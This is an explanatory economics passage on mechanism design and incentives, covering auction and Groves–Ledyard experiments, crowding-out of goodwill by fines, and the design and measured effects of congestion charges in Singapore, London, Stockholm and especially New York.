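A dominant strategy can be hard to recognize. Suppose a painting is worth $90 to a bidder in a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Depending on what the others bid, bidding $90 might win nothing, and bidding $100 might win the painting for $10. To see that $90 is still the best bid, the bidder has to compare the results of the two bids separately for each set of bids the others might make.

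If the price instead rises until only one bidder is left, the choice is simpler. Below $90, quitting earns nothing, and a bidder who stays in cannot lose money as long as they quit at $90. Above $90, staying in earns nothing at best. Economists call staying in until $90 and then quitting an obviously dominant strategy. This means that wherever a person might first depart from the strategy, the worst result of keeping to it is at least as good as the best result of departing.

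A 2015 experiment with 144 students at Ohio State University compared the two kinds of rule in groups of four. In the auctions, the error is the average gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value.

| | Best choice dominant but not obvious | Best choice obvious |
|---|---|---|
| Auction error, rounds 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Auction error, rounds 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Prize games that ended in the wrong outcome | 36% | 7% |

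In the prize games, students divided four cash prizes of known value. Under the less obvious rule, they all submitted rankings, and a computer went through the students in turn, giving each the prize they had ranked highest among those left. To do as well as possible, students only had to rank the prizes by value, but 29% of the rankings contained errors. Under the obvious rule, each student took a prize when their turn came.

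Familiarity with rising-price auctions does not seem to explain the difference. Students again made much smaller errors with a rising price in a variant with a random surcharge, which they were unlikely to have seen before.

People also misreport when much more is at stake. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) discusses the system that assigns American medical graduates to hospitals. An applicant has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being able to gain from a false ranking, and the organizers prominently advise honesty. Even so, 17% of surveyed applicants said they had not ranked jobs truthfully. In a paid experiment with medical students who had just been through the system, 23% submitted false rankings.

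A rising price is difficult to adapt to a public project. The auction is simple because anyone who quits knows they will go without the painting. If quitting also guaranteed going without the drain, any one neighbour could stop it for everyone. That rule would be simpler, but the town could no longer weigh Flo's benefit against Dan's loss. Under the rule that does weigh them, honesty isn't obviously dominant for Dan, because an honest report might leave him with a loss of 40, while a report of −500 might cost him nothing if Eve also exaggerates.

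### Learning under the Groves–Ledyard mechanism

People have to learn what to request in the Groves–Ledyard mechanism, and the size of the penalty for an unusual request matters a lot.

Chen and Plott (1996), in *The Groves-Ledyard mechanism*, ran four experiments, each with five students from the California Institute of Technology. Each group played 25 paid rounds with the penalty parameter γ set to 1 and 25 with it set to 100, and two of the four groups faced the high penalty first. The students had detailed payoff tables. The efficient amount was always 5 units, although one of the five students was harmed by every unit.

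| | γ = 1 | γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that matched the equilibrium | 38% | 80% |
| Rounds with exactly 5 units | 28% | 47% |
| Average amount supplied | 4.70 | 4.91 |
| Share of the greatest possible payoff | 91.1% | 97.7% |

The person harmed by the good lost only 0.4 points by being one unit away from their best request when γ was 1, compared with 40 points when γ was 100. In one low-penalty session, this person's equilibrium request was −1, but they requested −2 in 24 of the 25 rounds. Another member, whose equilibrium request was 3, requested 5 or 6 in 21 rounds. Such errors partly cancel in the total, and the penalties only move money between members, so the group can do well even when its members are far from equilibrium.

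People's reactions to one another also matter. Suppose the benefit of a further unit to person *i* falls by *b*ᵢ with each unit supplied. This person's best request rises when others request more, or at least does not fall, if

γ ≥ *n* × *b*ᵢ.

A game is called supermodular if each person gains more from raising their own request when others raise theirs. In such games, many ways of learning lead to equilibrium. If the penalty is too small to make the game supermodular, people may overcorrect, all cutting their requests when the total is too high and then all raising them again.

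In Chen and Plott's experiment, the largest *b*ᵢ was 3.6, so the threshold was 18. At γ = 1, four of the five people had reason to change their requests in the opposite direction from the others, and only 40% of requests were the best reply to the previous round. At γ = 100, nobody had reason to do this, and 80% of requests were the best reply.

*When Does Learning in Games Generate Convergence to Nash Equilibria* (Chen and Gazzale, 2004) tested the theory in a related game about external costs. Play converged significantly better at or near the threshold than far below it, but convergence did not differ significantly between the threshold and a point just below it. This agrees with the levee example for Al, Betty and Charlie, where the threshold is 6 but best replies settled in two rounds at γ = 3.

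Later tests support the main finding. One ran for 100 rounds with seven groups at each penalty level, and γ = 100 again did much better than γ = 1. Both penalty levels did better than a rival mechanism by Mark Walker, which looks better in theory because nobody loses by taking part in equilibrium. Van Essen, Lazzati and Walker (2012) note that the Groves–Ledyard mechanism has come close to its equilibrium only under some parameter values.

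### When a price weakens goodwill

All these mechanisms add payments to whatever motives people already have. The calculation goes wrong if the payments change those motives.

The best-known example is *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa. When parents collected their children late, a teacher had to wait with them. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, less than $3, for parents who were at least ten minutes late. The number of late parents about doubled over the next few weeks, with no similar rise at the four centres without a fine. When the six centres dropped the fine after 12 weeks, lateness stayed high.

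Parents may have felt guilty about making a teacher wait until the fine made the extra time seem like a service they were paying for. Or they may have feared a worse consequence, such as losing their place, and taken the small fine as a sign that this would not happen. In that case, their motives had not changed. The study cannot fully separate these two explanations.

The fine increased lateness, which the centres had wanted to reduce, but this does not prove that it was harmful. If 10 shekels had covered the cost of the teacher's time, parents who came late and paid might have been making an efficient choice, like drivers who pay a correctly priced toll.

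A similar result comes from Norway, where some hospitals could charge municipalities that were slow to find care places for patients ready to leave. In a 2010 study, Tor Helge Holmås and colleagues found that patients stayed in hospital longer where these fines were used.

The token game shows why a small payment is riskier than a large one. If a player gets satisfaction worth 0.7 from each token contributed, contributing is worth 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1, more than the 1 from keeping the token. Now suppose any tax makes contributing feel like a business decision and reduces the satisfaction to 0.1.

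| Tax on kept tokens | Value of contributing | Value of keeping | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1 | Contribute |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Keep |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Contribute |

The tax of 0.7 leads both this player and someone who gets no satisfaction from giving to contribute. The tax of 0.3 has no effect on the selfish player and turns the generous one into a free rider.

Offers of money can backfire too. In 1993, Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village that was a candidate site for nuclear waste. About 51% said they would accept the facility. When the interviewers added an offer of yearly compensation, acceptance fell to about 25%. People might decide differently if the money were real, but the result suggests that a town could lose support for a project by offering to compensate the people it would harm.

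An incentive may also reveal something about the intentions of the person who imposes it. In a 2003 experiment by Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach, investors entrusted money to partners, who could return as much as they liked. Partners returned about 41% of what they had received when no fines were possible, about 30% when investors threatened to fine them for returning too little, and about 48% when investors could have threatened a fine but chose not to.

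### When incentives and goodwill reinforce each other

In a 2012 review of 50 experiments, Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes found that incentives often weaken people's social motives and less often strengthen them. They attribute the weakening to what people infer about whoever imposed the incentive, to moral choices coming to look like commercial ones, and to resentment at being controlled. Incentives can also change what people learn to value over time.

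The result can therefore depend on the details of the offer. Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson offered students in Gothenburg about $7 to take the health examination for becoming a blood donor. Among women, 52% agreed without payment, 30% agreed when offered the money, and 53% agreed when they could give it to charity. Men showed no significant change. In the United States, Nicola Lacetera and colleagues studied almost 14,000 Red Cross blood drives and found that rewards increased donations, and more valuable rewards increased them more. Part of the increase came from donors who would otherwise have gone to a neighbouring drive.

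Conditional cooperators stop contributing when they see others free ride, so a penalty that restrains free riders can keep everyone else willing to contribute. In many laboratory games, groups sustain high contributions when members can pay to punish those who give little.

A stated duty to contribute can increase cooperation even if the penalty behind it is weak. Roberto Galbiati and Pietro Vertova ran public goods games in which the rules stated a minimum contribution. They varied the minimum but held constant the financial reward for giving slightly more. People contributed more when the minimum was higher. Raising the minimum partway through also revived contributions, but only temporarily.

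In 2002, after a publicity campaign, Ireland introduced a 15-cent charge on plastic shopping bags. Unlike the fine in Haifa, the charge reduced the behavior it targeted. Bag use fell by more than 90%, and the charge was popular. It was small, like the fine, but shoppers had felt little guilt about taking free bags, so there was little goodwill to lose. The campaign also presented the charge as a way to reduce litter, and shoppers could avoid paying it by doing what the campaign asked.

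## Congestion charges in practice

Ireland could charge the same 15 cents for every plastic bag because one bag does about as much harm as another. The delay a car causes depends on the road and the time of day, so a Pigouvian toll would vary with both. Singapore, London, Stockholm and New York charge drivers to enter busy areas, but none charges exactly that toll.

| | What a car pays | How the price varies | Who sets it |
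|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, 1975 | S$3 a day | Free outside the morning peak | The government |
| Singapore, from 1998 | A charge at each gantry | By place and half-hour | The transport authority, using measured speeds |
| London, 2003 | £5 a day | Free at night and on weekends | The mayor |
| Stockholm, 2006 trial | 10–20 kronor per crossing, up to 60 a day | In steps through the day | The national parliament |
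| New York, from 2025 | $9 once a day | $2.25 overnight | State politicians and the transit authority's board |

### Singapore

From June 1975, drivers entering central Singapore between 7:30 and 9:30 a.m. had to buy and display a paper licence, which wardens checked at the entry points. The government wanted to cut morning traffic by 25–30%, but the number of vehicles entering fell by about 45%. Many drivers switched to the ring roads or waited until after 9:30, and within weeks the government extended the charge to 10:15. Some economists argued that the price was too high because it left central streets half empty while the roads around them were jammed. A toll of 0.75 on Pigou's narrow road would also leave that road underused.

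Singapore's paper licences covered any number of trips, so drivers paid nothing extra for repeat trips. In 1998, Singapore replaced the licences with electronic gantries that charge a car every time it passes. Traffic in the charged area fell by a further 10–15%, partly because drivers made fewer repeat trips.

Every three months, the Land Transport Authority compares measured speeds with a target range, such as 20–30 km/h on main roads. It raises the charge where traffic is slower than the target range and lowers it where traffic is faster. Like the rules that adjust tolls to observed traffic, this method requires no estimate of what drivers' time is worth, except in choosing the target. Singapore's newer system, ERP 2.0, is meant to allow real-time pricing of individual stretches of road, according to Jalota and colleagues.

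### London and Stockholm

London's congestion charge began in February 2003 at £5 a day, and successive mayors have raised it to £18. Someone who drives a van around the centre for ten hours pays the same as someone who drives in and parks. Residents of the zone have had a 90% discount, although their cars delay other people as much as anyone's.

Transport for London counted 18% fewer vehicles with four or more wheels entering the zone in the first year. It also timed journeys with survey cars and found that delays, compared with travel on empty streets at night, had fallen by about 30%. By 2007 delays were roughly as long as before the charge, though fewer vehicles were entering the zone. Transport for London blamed roadworks and the street space it had given to buses and pedestrians. That is plausible, but a comparison with 2002 cannot show how slow the streets would have been in 2007 without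 the charge.

Stockholm produced better evidence because it switched its charge on, off and on again. During a trial from January to July 2006, drivers paid each time they crossed the boundary in either direction, and paid most at rush hour. *Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes* (Prajapati, 2026) cites Jonas Eliasson's estimate that traffic across the boundary fell by about 20%. Traffic rose when the trial ended and fell again when the charge became permanent in 2007.

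Stockholm's stepped prices are closer than London's flat fee to the toll that replaces a queue in the bottleneck model. But after three rush-hour crossings at 20 kronor each, a driver reached the daily maximum charge, and further crossings that day were free. The main motorway past the centre also stayed free until 2016.

### How politics set New York's price

Vickrey first proposed charging drivers in Manhattan in the 1950s. *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026) lists the later attempts: Congress blocked a plan in 1977, another was withdrawn in 1987, and a third failed in the state Assembly in 2008. The state authorized the present charge in 2019, and the board of the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the subway and buses, approved a price of $15.

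Governor Kathy Hochul paused the programme in June 2024 and revived it that November at $9, although the harm done by traffic jams had not changed. Trotter (2026), in *How Kathy Hochul Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Congestion Pricing*, attributes the pause to the political controversy that Donald Trump had stirred up.

New York's congestion charge took effect on 5 January 2025. A car with an electronic toll tag pays $9 to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street from 5 am to 9 pm on weekdays and from 9 am to 9 pm at weekends. Large trucks pay up to $21.60. The car rate will rise to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031 (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2025, *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*).

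This differs from a Pigouvian toll in several ways:

- A driver who arrives at 5:15 in the morning pays as much as one who arrives at 8:30.
- The day's second entry is free, and so is any amount of driving inside the zone by someone who never leaves it.
- The highways along both edges of Manhattan are free.
- A taxi passenger pays only 75 cents per trip, and a ride-hailing passenger $1.50.

The flat daytime price may matter least. Jalota and colleagues model New York and find that, under conditions that fit its actual toll, the best flat toll would raise about 97% as much revenue as the best time-varying one, and total costs would be less than 1% above the minimum. However, their model charges everyone who drives.

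The low charge on taxis and ride-hailing is harder to defend, since a taxi or ride-hailing trip probably causes as much delay as a trip by private car. Ostrovsky and Yang (2025) point out that private cars are a minority of the traffic inside the zone, so the scheme puts its highest charge on the smaller share of traffic.

### Did Manhattan's traffic get faster?

Published measures of New York's traffic seem to contradict one another. Most of the measures in the table come from SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026), an analysis of public records.

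| What is measured | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles entering in 2025 | A baseline from earlier years' counts | 11% fewer |
| Weekday entries, March to mid-September 2026 | The same period of 2025 | 3.4% fewer |
| Vehicle speeds in 2025, from the state | Before the toll | 4% faster |
| Yellow-taxi speeds, from the city | The city's earlier records | 6.5 mph, the lowest yet |
| Speeds in Google Maps data | An estimate of New York without the toll | 11% faster |
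| Traffic at street counters in the zone | Streets north of 60th Street | 42% less |

The 2026 entry count is the most reliable figure because the same cameras counted vehicles in both years, and it shows no sign of traffic returning. Entries by cars, pickups and vans fell by 7%, while entries by taxis and for-hire cars, which pay the small charge per trip, rose by 2%. But entry counts are a poor guide to speed. The number of vehicles entering central Manhattan has fallen by about a quarter since the late 1990s, yet taxis got slower during the 2010s.

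Because traffic also changes for other reasons, Cook and colleagues used other large American cities to predict what speeds in New York would have been without the toll. In the first two months, average weekday speeds in the zone rose 18%, from 8.2 to 9.7 mph. Traffic also sped up in most other cities that winter, so they estimated the toll's own effect at 15%. The effect later settled at about 10%, perhaps because some drivers returned once they noticed that the roads were faster. New roads often fill up until the gain in speed disappears, but the toll continues to discourage some trips.

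This comparison could be consistent with the record-low taxi speed if traffic would have been even slower without the toll. The two measures also cover different vehicles and hours.

Prajapati's 42% estimate is hard to reconcile with an 11% fall in entries. Prajapati compares streets inside the zone with streets just north of it. If drivers moved from the former to the latter, the comparison counts each of them twice, as a loss inside the zone and a gain outside it.

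Prajapati also found 25% more traffic on East River bridges, which could mean that drivers were avoiding the toll, but this was a simple before-and-after comparison. Cook and colleagues found that speeds on the main roads into the zone rose by 6.4%, which would be surprising if many more cars were using them. Speeds also rose by 1–1.5% on highways and main roads where few of the cars were going to or from the zone.

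Small changes in traffic can change speeds a lot where the delay curve is steep. After the toll began, traffic density changed by similar amounts on the Queensboro Bridge and in the Holland Tunnel. Cook and colleagues found that speeds rose by over 5 mph more on the bridge because it had been operating at a steeper part of the curve. An efficient toll would therefore be higher for the bridge, but New York charges the same for both, apart from a partial credit for drivers who have already paid to use the tunnel.

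### Ambulances and air

Faster streets also help people who are not driving. In *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time*, Chikish, Colman and colleagues (2026) compared ambulance response times close to 60th Street, the zone's boundary, on either side. They chose this over comparing the zone with the rest of the city because the fire department had also begun requiring ambulances to go to the nearest hospital. Their comparison separates the effect of the charge from that of the new rule if the rule affected both sides alike.

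Chikish and colleagues report that, near the boundary, traffic fell by 18–21% and ambulance travel times fell by 63–70 seconds. They found little sign that the delays had moved to neighbouring streets. A toll based only on the value of drivers' time would leave out the benefit of faster ambulance journeys.

The evidence on air pollution is weaker. *congestion pricing in Manhattan did not significantly improve air quality* (Spangler, 2026) describes the city's own report, which found that almost none of the changes in pollution over the first year were statistically significant. Cook and colleagues also found no detectable effect on fine particles. An earlier study, covered by Harvey (2025) in *Congestion pricing is working in New York City*, found that pollution had fallen across all five boroughs and beyond. In the MTA's *Less Traffic, Better Transit*, a statement for the toll's first anniversary,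 Mayor Zohran Mamdani said that air quality was improving.

A fall in fine particles over such a wide area would be surprising, since the toll affected traffic far less outside the zone than inside it. A small improvement is still possible, because cars are only one source of these particles and weather moves them around. For now, the time saved is a stronger argument for New York's toll than cleaner air.

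### The toll in court

Drivers can avoid the toll only by not making the trip, so opponents have tried to have it abolished. Two suburban counties, Rockland and Orange, argued that the toll was an unauthorized tax and restricted the constitutional right to travel. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected both arguments on 13 July 2026, according to TaxProf Blog's *Second Circuit Rejects Counties’ Suit Against NYC Congestion Toll* (2026).

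The federal government tried to end the programme from above. In February 2025, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy moved to withdraw the approval that the previous administration had given, and the MTA sued. Judge Lewis Liman temporarily blocked the government that May. In his *Opinion and Order* of 3 March 2026, he ruled for the MTA, calling the government's decision-making "arbitrary and capricious". He did not bar future attempts to end the toll, as 6sqft's *Congestion pricing lives on* (2026) notes. (Political Wire's *Judge Blocks Trump From Killing NYC Congestion Pricing* (2026) carries the date 24 November, but it quotes a statement Hochul made on 3 March and appears to concern the same ruling.)

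The government appealed in June 2026. Its two main arguments were that the case belonged in a court for contract disputes and that an agency can reconsider an approval it has given (Colon, 2026, *Feds Characterize Trump As Mercurial King*). The appeal was still pending in November, as was a suit by the town of Hempstead, which Colon (2026) covers in *MTA Attorneys Accuse Feds Of Ethical Breach In Congestion Pricing Lawsuit*.

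On 18 November, the Federal Highway Administration offered $100 million in grants that other cities could use for traffic programmes, including congestion pricing. Nessen (2026), in *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC*, reports that the Department of Transportation did not respond when asked why its view seemed to have changed.

### Responses that help and responses that cheat

A driver's response to the toll helps if it reduces other people's delays as well as the driver's own bill. Taking the train saves the $9 toll and removes a car from the road. A driver who hides their number plate also saves $9, but still delays everyone else as much as before.

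Travelling at a quieter time usually lowers the charge. A large truck pays $5.40 at night instead of $21.60, and Streetsblog NYC's *How Congestion Pricing Proved the Haters Wrong* (2026) reports signs that deliveries have moved to the night. Many car drivers made fewer trips instead. *Public transit gains and spatially uneven travel demand changes* (2026) finds that transit gained riders, though changes in travel varied from place to place.

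A sudden drop in price can also encourage useless waiting. A driver who reaches the boundary at 8:50 pm saves $6.75 by waiting ten minutes, which is worthwhile if they value their time at less than $40.50 an hour. Singapore added intermediate prices between some half-hour periods because drivers were speeding up or slowing down to get the lower rate.

Carpooling can help even before the authority returns any revenue. In *Congestion pricing, carpooling, and commuter welfare*, Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2023) consider 7,200 commuters who want to cross a bottleneck between eight and nine o'clock, when it can carry only 3,600 cars. If everyone drives alone, queueing and travelling at inconvenient times cost each person between $4 and $8.

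Suppose two people each dislike sharing a car as much as losing $1. Without a toll, neither has a reason to share, because each would still wait in the queue, and one car fewer does not noticeably shorten it. A toll of just over $2 per car makes sharing worthwhile, because they can split it. Each then pays about $1 in toll and puts up with $1 worth of inconvenience, and everyone can cross on time.

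Detours help only if the other route has room. Evidence from earlier schemes is mixed. Cook and colleagues cite one study that found less traffic on the free roads leading into central London, and another that found more on roads drivers could use to avoid central Milan. In the first two months of New York's charge, speeds within the Bronx fell by 2.5%, even though trips from there to the zone became faster.

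Exemptions give people a reason to change what they drive or whom they carry. In the 1970s, Singapore let cars with at least four occupants enter free, and some drivers picked up strangers at bus stops. This made better use of the road, though some of the passengers would otherwise have taken the bus. London exempted minicabs until 2019, so the charge did nothing to discourage them from entering the zone. The number entering each day rose from about 4,000 in 2003 to more than 18,000, mostly because ride-hailing grew. Alternative-fuel cars may pollute less than other cars, but they take up as much road, and Sweden stopped exempting them in Stockholm as they became more common.

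Drivers can avoid the whole charge by hiding or falsifying their number plates, and a copied plate sends the bill to another car's owner. A panel appointed by the MTA estimated that evasion at the authority's toll bridges and tunnels cost $46 million in 2022, before the congestion charge began. If the police catch one in 200 evading trips, the penalty for avoiding a $9 toll has to exceed $1,800 to deter a driver who cares only about money. More frequent checks would allow a lower penalty but would cost more.

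### Mexico City's second cars

A city can restrict driving instead of charging for it. In 1989, Mexico City began keeping most cars off the road one weekday a week, with the day set by the last digit of the number plate. If nobody had adapted, this would have removed about a fifth of those cars each weekday.

Lucas Davis (2008) compared hourly pollution records from before and after the ban began and found no improvement in air quality and no shift to the subway or buses. The number of registered vehicles rose, and more of them were old and polluting. Many households had apparently bought a second car with a different plate.

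Suppose that driving on the banned day is worth $12 a week to a household and an old second car costs $8 a week to keep. The household buys the car and gains $4 a week. It can then drive every weekday without paying for the delay it causes, and on three of the five weekdays it can have two cars on the road. A toll gives the household no such reason to buy a second car, because it has to pay whenever either car enters.

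The ban also applies regardless of how much a trip is worth to the driver. It can stop someone who would pay $50 to reach a hospital while letting through someone who would have accepted $1 to stay home. Unlike a toll, it raises no money to compensate anyone.

### Who pays and who gains

Critics of New York's toll worry that it falls hardest on low-income people. Drivers who pay it may well be worse off before any revenue is returned to them. Before the toll, an average trip into the zone took 36 minutes. Cook and colleagues estimate that the toll made trips into the zone 3.7% faster and trips out of it 6.2% faster. If the trip home also took 36 minutes, a commuter now saves about 3.4 minutes a day for $9. The time saved justifies the toll only for drivers who value an hour at at least about $160, though some drivers also value a more predictable journey.

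Most trips in the region never enter the zone, and their drivers save time without paying the toll. A half-hour trip that becomes 1% faster saves only 18 seconds, but a million such trips save about 5,000 hours. In an earlier revision of their paper, Cook and colleagues estimated that drivers as a group gained at least $14.3 million a week, after subtracting tolls but before counting any benefit from the revenue. New York's drivers fared better than those in the earlier one-road example, where every existing driver lost before the refund, because the toll also speeds up many roads that remain free.

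The people who pay are rarely the city's poorest. The magazine Governing reported in 2024 that, according to some studies, very few of those who commute to Manhattan by car have low incomes. Most commuters already used public transport. The early estimates by Cook and colleagues also show that speeds on trips to the zone rose by 8–9% from neighbourhoods at every income level.

Such averages do not help a low-paid night cleaner who has no train home. New York gives drivers with low incomes half off after their first ten trips in a month. Someone who drives in on 20 days pays $135 instead of $180, which is still a lot. A discount from the first trip would help more, but it would also weaken the incentive to leave the car at home. A fixed monthly payment, made whether or not the person drives, would preserve that incentive.

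The toll brought in $562 million in 2025 and is expected to finance $15 billion of transit improvements, according to Transport Topics' *Federal Judge Backs MTA in New York Congestion Toll Case*. Earthjustice, an environmental law group involved in the litigation, lists station elevators, electric buses and an extension of the Second Avenue subway among the projects. This spending helps public transport users, including many who could never afford to drive into Manhattan, much more than it helps people who have to keep driving. Refunding the money equally would benefit both groups but would not pay for the trains that give drivers an alternative.

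### Why support grew after the charges began

Cook and colleagues cite figures showing that 36% of Stockholm residents supported the charge before it began and 66% did a year later. In New York, support was 29% in December 2024, shortly before the launch. Cook and colleagues also cite two studies that found that voters' opinions of the toll improved afterwards. Dreyfuss, who wrote one of them, attributes this to how hard it is to foresee how everyone else will respond.

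In the earlier example with one road, a toll of 1/3 leaves those who keep driving only 1/6 worse off before any refund, because some people stop driving and the road gets faster. Someone who makes this mistake and imagines the same traffic as before expects to lose the full 1/3, twice the actual loss.

Some of the harms people feared may also not occur. In New York, Cook and colleagues found no detectable effect on the number of people visiting the zone or on spending in its shops and restaurants. Opinion may also shift simply because people get used to a charge, whether or not it has made them better off.

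The timing of a vote can decide the result. Stockholm held its referendum in September 2006, after residents had lived with the charge for seven months, and about 53% of the city's voters chose to keep it. Voters who had never tried a charge rejected one in Edinburgh in 2005, with 74% against, and in Greater Manchester in 2008, with 79% against.
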